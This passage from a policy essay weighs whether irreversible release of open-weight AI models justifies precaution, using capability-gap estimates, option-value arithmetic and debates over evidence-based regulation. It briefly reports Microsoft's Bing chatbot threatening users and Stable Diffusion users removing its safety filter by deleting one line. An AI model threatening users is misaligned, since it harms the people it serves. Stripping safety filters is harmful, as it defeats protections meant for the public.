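Anthropic's judgments about its own models are more worrying. In a 2023 statement that Seger and colleagues quote, the company said that AI's effect on biological misuse was "likely small today" but could become real within two or three years. That period has passed. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower threshold covers help with existing weapons, and the higher one covers novel weapons.

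These findings don't contradict each other. Opus 5.5 came out more than a year after the models in the trial. The trial also measured whether novices did better, whereas a company may treat a threshold as reached because it can't rule out the danger. Zhang reports that Anthropic was close to doing this for its higher threshold in February 2026. After extensive testing of Claude Opus 4.6, it could not confidently rule out that the model would help state weapons programs with moderate resources, and it warned that a clear answer might soon be "difficult or impossible". Zhang also quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

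Krueger's point can be overstated. A well-run trial that finds no benefit is some evidence that the model is safe in the hands of the kind of user tested. If a strong model doesn't help novices, a weaker one probably won't either. But we can't infer from a weak model's failure to help them that a stronger one will also fail. Laboratory trials also take so long that newer models have usually overtaken the ones tested by the time the results appear. The trial by Hong and colleagues came out in the same month as Anthropic's warning about Opus 4.6.

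### Can closed models serve as a preview?

Researchers can get evidence about future open models by testing today's best closed models, which are usually ahead. They then need to estimate how long open models will take to catch up.

The most recent estimate puts the leading open-weight model about three months behind closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open-weight model's score on a general capability index and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its weights came out on November 4. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap has no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025.

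Open models seem to be further behind in hacking. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) gives that estimate for GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index in October. Lyptus Research put the gap at 5.7 months. It also estimated that the length of tasks models can handle doubles every 5.7 months, so open models could handle tasks about half as long as closed ones could.

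The true gaps between open and closed models may be larger than measured. *How far behind are open models*, by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. It adds that private tests may overstate the gap, because the outside companies that host open models for those tests may run them badly. Raschka points out that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

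If open models trail closed ones by six or seven months, defenders would have until about the middle of 2027 before an open model matched GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the gap as time to prepare. But the gap may be shrinking, since AISI found it was four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI also warns that its result is "not predictive" of whether open models will repeat the big jumps that closed models made in April 2026, and warns against applying it to capabilities other than hacking.

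Even within hacking, how far an open-weight model trails closed ones can depend on the task. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks that test particular skills, but on long attacks against a simulated network it matched a model almost seven months older. An analyst who knew only the short-task result would have overestimated how well GLM-5.2 would do on the long attacks.

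Score comparisons also leave out price. AISI compared Anthropic's Opus 4.5 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro on tasks that both models solved every time. At advertised prices, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's model cost $0.28. For tasks like these, an attacker with a fixed budget could make about 45 times as many attempts with the open model. Attackers can also fine-tune open weights for a particular crime, and AISI made no special effort to maximize the performance of the open models it tested.

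Tests of closed models can therefore give early warning of a capability, but someone still has to test the open model before its release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Governments can do this too if they get access early enough. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had announced it would publish the weights of Kimi K3 at the end of July 2026. British and American government testers published their findings about a week earlier, on July 23, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

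## Does irreversible release justify precaution before harm is shown?

A developer can publish a closed model's weights later, but can't take them back once they're published. This asymmetry can justify waiting even if the model is probably safe and nobody has been harmed yet. It doesn't always, because waiting has drawbacks and sometimes prevents no harm.

### No undo

Seger and colleagues write that open release has no "undo" function. A developer can release a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. For example, users of Stability AI's Stable Diffusion could remove its safety filter by deleting a single line of code. The company excluded inappropriate content from the training data for later versions, but that did not change the copies people already had.

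Kapoor and colleagues also call open release irreversible, but the two groups disagree about what should follow from it.

Releasing a closed model isn't perfectly reversible either. Seger and colleagues expected weights to leak often, since the files were usually smaller than 256 gigabytes and easy to share without a trace. A closed model can also help someone do permanent damage before its developer notices, but the developer can then block that user and fix the model for everyone else.

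Seger and colleagues conclude that developers who plan to publish weights should test more thoroughly than they otherwise would. They also recommend releasing models in stages, so that developers can observe misuse while they can still change course. OpenAI released its early language model GPT-2 in stages, and meanwhile worked with research institutions to study the model's biases and find ways of detecting text it had written. If the threats still outweigh the benefits, Seger and colleagues would withhold the weights "at least initially".

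Seger and colleagues take a milder position than the strictest versions of the precautionary principle, which would require a developer to prove a model safe before releasing it. They still want evidence of danger before a developer withholds a model, but they accept evidence from tests, even if the model hasn't harmed anyone.

### What waiting is worth

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, made the general argument in 1974, with environmental decisions such as building on unspoiled land in mind. If one choice is permanent, the other is reversible, and more information is expected, the reversible choice has extra value. Economists call this option value, and a simple comparison of acting now with never acting omits it.

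Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it gains 10 if it is safe and loses 100 if it is dangerous:

release now: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

The result is positive, so a developer who had to choose between releasing now and never releasing should release. But suppose the developer can also wait a year, which costs 2 of the 10 and reveals whether the model is dangerous. It would then publish only a safe model:

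wait, then decide: 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 0 = 7.6

Waiting gives up 1.9 on average (95% of 2) and avoids an expected loss of 5, so it comes out 3.1 ahead.

With these payoffs, waiting is better than releasing now if the chance of danger is above about 2%. Releasing now is better than never releasing if the chance is below about 9%. Between 2% and 9%, the developer should wait even though an immediate release would do more good than harm on average. So someone who argues for a delay doesn't have to show that the release would be bad on balance.

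Small changes to the story can reverse the answer:

| Situation | Release now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting reveals whether the model is dangerous | 4.5 | 7.6 |
| Waiting teaches nothing, and the developer publishes a year later anyway | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Waiting reveals the truth, but a rival's equivalent model causes the same loss anyway | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Waiting teaches nothing, but better defenses cut the loss from 100 to 40 | 4.5 | 5.6 |

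### When a delay pays off

Waiting is justified only if the developer learns something in the meantime, but its test for danger doesn't have to be perfect. If the test never raises false alarms, waiting is better than releasing now as long as the test catches more than 38% of dangerous models. False alarms raise that threshold because each one keeps a safe model from the public.

Some uncertainty does not go away with time. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the framework's authors, compare two examples in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, and further measurements settled the question. But more observation is unlikely to settle how likely nuclear war is in the next decade. Similarly, a year of testing might show whether a model can design a working cyberattack,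 but it is unlikely to show whether some terrorist will use the model.

Keeping the weights private can also slow learning about the model, because it limits outside research and because some abilities come to light only after deployment. A staged release helps with the second problem, since the developer can observe how customers use the closed version, though not what people would do with the weights after fine-tuning them.

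The loss also has to be avoidable. In the example, waiting remains the better choice only if there is less than a 62% chance that somebody else's model will cause the same disaster. Competitors catch up. Seger and colleagues cite estimates that matching GPT-3, the most powerful foundation model available in June 2020, cost at least $4.6 million at first and $450,000 by September 2022. If open-weight models are only three to seven months behind the best closed ones, a developer that withholds a leading model may be delaying the danger by less than a year. But waiting also sacrifices less if the rival's model is equivalent, because people will get most of the benefits from that model too.

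The last row of the table shows that delaying the danger can be worthwhile even if nobody learns anything, provided defenders use the time to prepare. If hospitals fix their software and DNA suppliers start screening orders during a year's delay, the eventual release will be less harmful. In the example, defenders would have to cut the loss by more than 38% to justify the wait.

Finally, the losses from delay must be small enough. A developer with a perfect test should wait if waiting would lose less than about 5.3 of the 10, and otherwise release. For a model that defenders need, the losses include the damage from attacks they would have stopped with it. They also include much of the model's useful life if newer models overtake it within months.

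### Who has to prove what

Kapoor and colleagues ask for research first and intervention later, which leaves the burden of proof with people who want restrictions. Even if the marginal risk proves significant, their example of a further step is strengthening the systems that attackers target rather than limiting releases. They also want governments to justify any rule that places a heavy burden on open developers. The framework doesn't ask for less evidence when a decision is permanent, although the option-value argument suggests it should.

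*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several examples of others applying a similar standard to AI policy as a whole. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand the marginal risks of AI. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued in 2024 that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies.

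There is a good case for requiring evidence before regulating. A government that acts on a guess may regulate the wrong thing, for example by restricting a chatbot when a biological attack would be easiest to stop at the supplier of the materials. Many supporters of evidence-based policy still want governments to encourage testing before release, protect independent researchers from legal threats and collect incident reports. They also acknowledge that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation for years.

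Casper and colleagues make more of that history. They also argue that the available evidence is a biased sample of the truth:

- Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in February 2023, and the company never published a report on what had gone wrong.
- Researchers study what they can measure, and many effects on society are hard to reproduce in a laboratory.
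- A clean record can be misleading when the danger is a rare disaster. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it in 1986.

The Challenger example is the most relevant to open weights, where one bad release could outweigh many harmless ones. The tobacco comparison is weaker because it shows that people can abuse a demand for evidence, but not that this demand is unreasonable. Casper and colleagues also complain that the 2024 article didn't disclose the industry ties of five of its seventeen authors. That is a reason to read the article carefully, but it doesn't refute the argument.

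Casper and colleagues' distinction between substantive and process rules is more useful. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their AI systems. Process rules govern how they go about it, for instance by requiring them to register large models, assess the risks, let an outsider check the assessment and report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these cost less and produce the missing evidence.

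Casper and colleagues don't write about open weights in particular, but their argument supports requiring a risk assessment before each release of a highly capable model. It doesn't establish that governments should ban open releases now, because a ban on publishing weights is a substantive rule. The two sides disagree less than their slogans make it seem, since many people in the evidence-based camp also favor testing before release, though more often through incentives than through legal requirements.

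Open weights make some process rules less useful. Casper and colleagues want developers to monitor how people use their models and to document how they would shut a model down. A developer can't do much of either once the weights are on other people's computers, so more depends on the checks before release. Seger and colleagues note that liability law lets courts make a developer pay for harm after it happens, but only regulation can enforce safety measures before the weights are released.

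Both sides could move past the dispute by agreeing in advance on what evidence would trigger what response. People who expect the danger in one year and people who expect it in twenty could accept the same rule. For open weights, the trigger would have to be a test result, because if governments wait for a documented attack, the model that made it possible will already be on thousands of computers.

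### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor reject basing policy on numbers like the 5% in the example. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of past accidents, but nobody has comparable data for AI catastrophes or a precise model of how they would happen. Forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The size of the loss and the benefits of openness are just as uncertain.

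This is a serious problem for using the calculation to set policy, but it doesn't favor immediate release. A developer that publishes weights is also making assumptions about how likely and how bad the harm would be, even if it never writes down a number. The calculation can at least show which assumptions would make release sensible.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state can't legitimately restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This argument applies to governments much more than to developers. A company that withholds its own model isn't restricting anyone else's freedom to publish, so it can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a legislature would need.

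Their alternative is resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it. They draw on work by Marchant and Stevens, who described four approaches to new technology. Risk analysis and precaution apply before deployment, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider both poorly suited to AI because its risks are so hard to identify in advance. Liability applies afterward, and it is difficult to establish who caused what. Resilience, the fourth approach, combines early action with a response to harm. A follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, contrasts it with "the false comfort of prediction".

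Measures such as early warning systems, legal protection for whistleblowers and money for defenders who adopt AI help no matter which model an attacker uses, including one that leaked or came from abroad. Screening synthetic DNA orders also helps against attackers who don't use AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider open releases a way to build resilience, because they promote competition and give more defenders access to good models. But they warn that openness could make a superintelligent AI harder to control if their view of AI turns out to be wrong. They therefore recommend promoting openness cautiously, for now, while improving governments' readiness to change course. Irreversibility is a problem for this position, because a government can change its policy on future releases, but models released under the old policy will remain available.

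Another difficulty is that governments have built little of this resilience. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call it "the most neglected component" of the defenses against AI risks and say it must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which makes the neglect more dangerous. Plans to build defenses later offer little reassurance if the weights are released before those defenses are ready.

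### Restrictions have costs and can last

Withholding a model means losing the benefits of openness. Seger and colleagues concede that a company could also use safety as an excuse to gain an advantage over competitors. They propose substitutes for open release, such as special access for selected researchers, and suggest that an independent body choose the researchers, since developers would otherwise decide who gets to study their models.

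Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about what happens when a government tries to enforce restrictions on everyone. If only a few companies control the best models, many products will depend on the same ones, and a single flaw in a model could affect all of those products. Because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training costs keep falling, they expect governments would need increasingly harsh measures to enforce the restrictions.

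*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) doesn't rule out precaution, but argues that it needs a stronger justification than a response to demonstrated harm, especially if a less restrictive alternative would work. It also warns that a restriction meant for one dangerous model could become a permanent power over what people may build and publish, in which case the precaution would itself be hard to reverse.

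Their main historical example is encryption. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, sought a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action later rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The example supports their claim that early restrictions can threaten large benefits that few people foresee. But it also shows that governments can lift restrictions, whereas nobody could have recalled the encryption software once it was released.

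Narayanan and Kapoor also grant that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run, and that testing before deployment could give defenders time to prepare. If restrictions can delay access by only a few months, they say, the urgent priority is to use those months to build resilience. This is close to the last row of the table, where a delay helps because defenders use it. So the case for resilience is a better argument against long-term bans than against short delays.

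### NTIA's middle course

In 2024, NTIA considered restricting the availability of weights, accepting or promoting openness, and a middle option of continuing to evaluate open models while building the capacity to respond to specific risks. Its report recommended the middle option and advised against restrictions "at this time". NTIA concluded that the evidence was not sufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate.

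NTIA's recommendation against restrictions covered only "currently available systems", according to its fact sheet, so it didn't approve stronger models in advance. NTIA in effect preserved the government's option to act later. That is sensible when the next models are unlikely to be very dangerous, and it avoids the harm a premature ban would do. But the government can keep its policy options open and still lose the chance to withhold a particular model. Monitoring protects that chance only if officials examine the model before its weights are public. Afterward, they can only strengthen defenses and pursue the people who misuse it.

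The plan lost its political backing when President Trump, after taking office in January 2025, overturned the Biden executive order that had commissioned the report. The next month, Casper and colleagues warned that this might permanently stall a Commerce Department proposal to make developers report on their models and computing power. In 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on widely supported measures such as transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers.

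Some of the monitoring happened anyway, including the American government's tests of Kimi K3, but the published findings gave defenders only about a week's notice.
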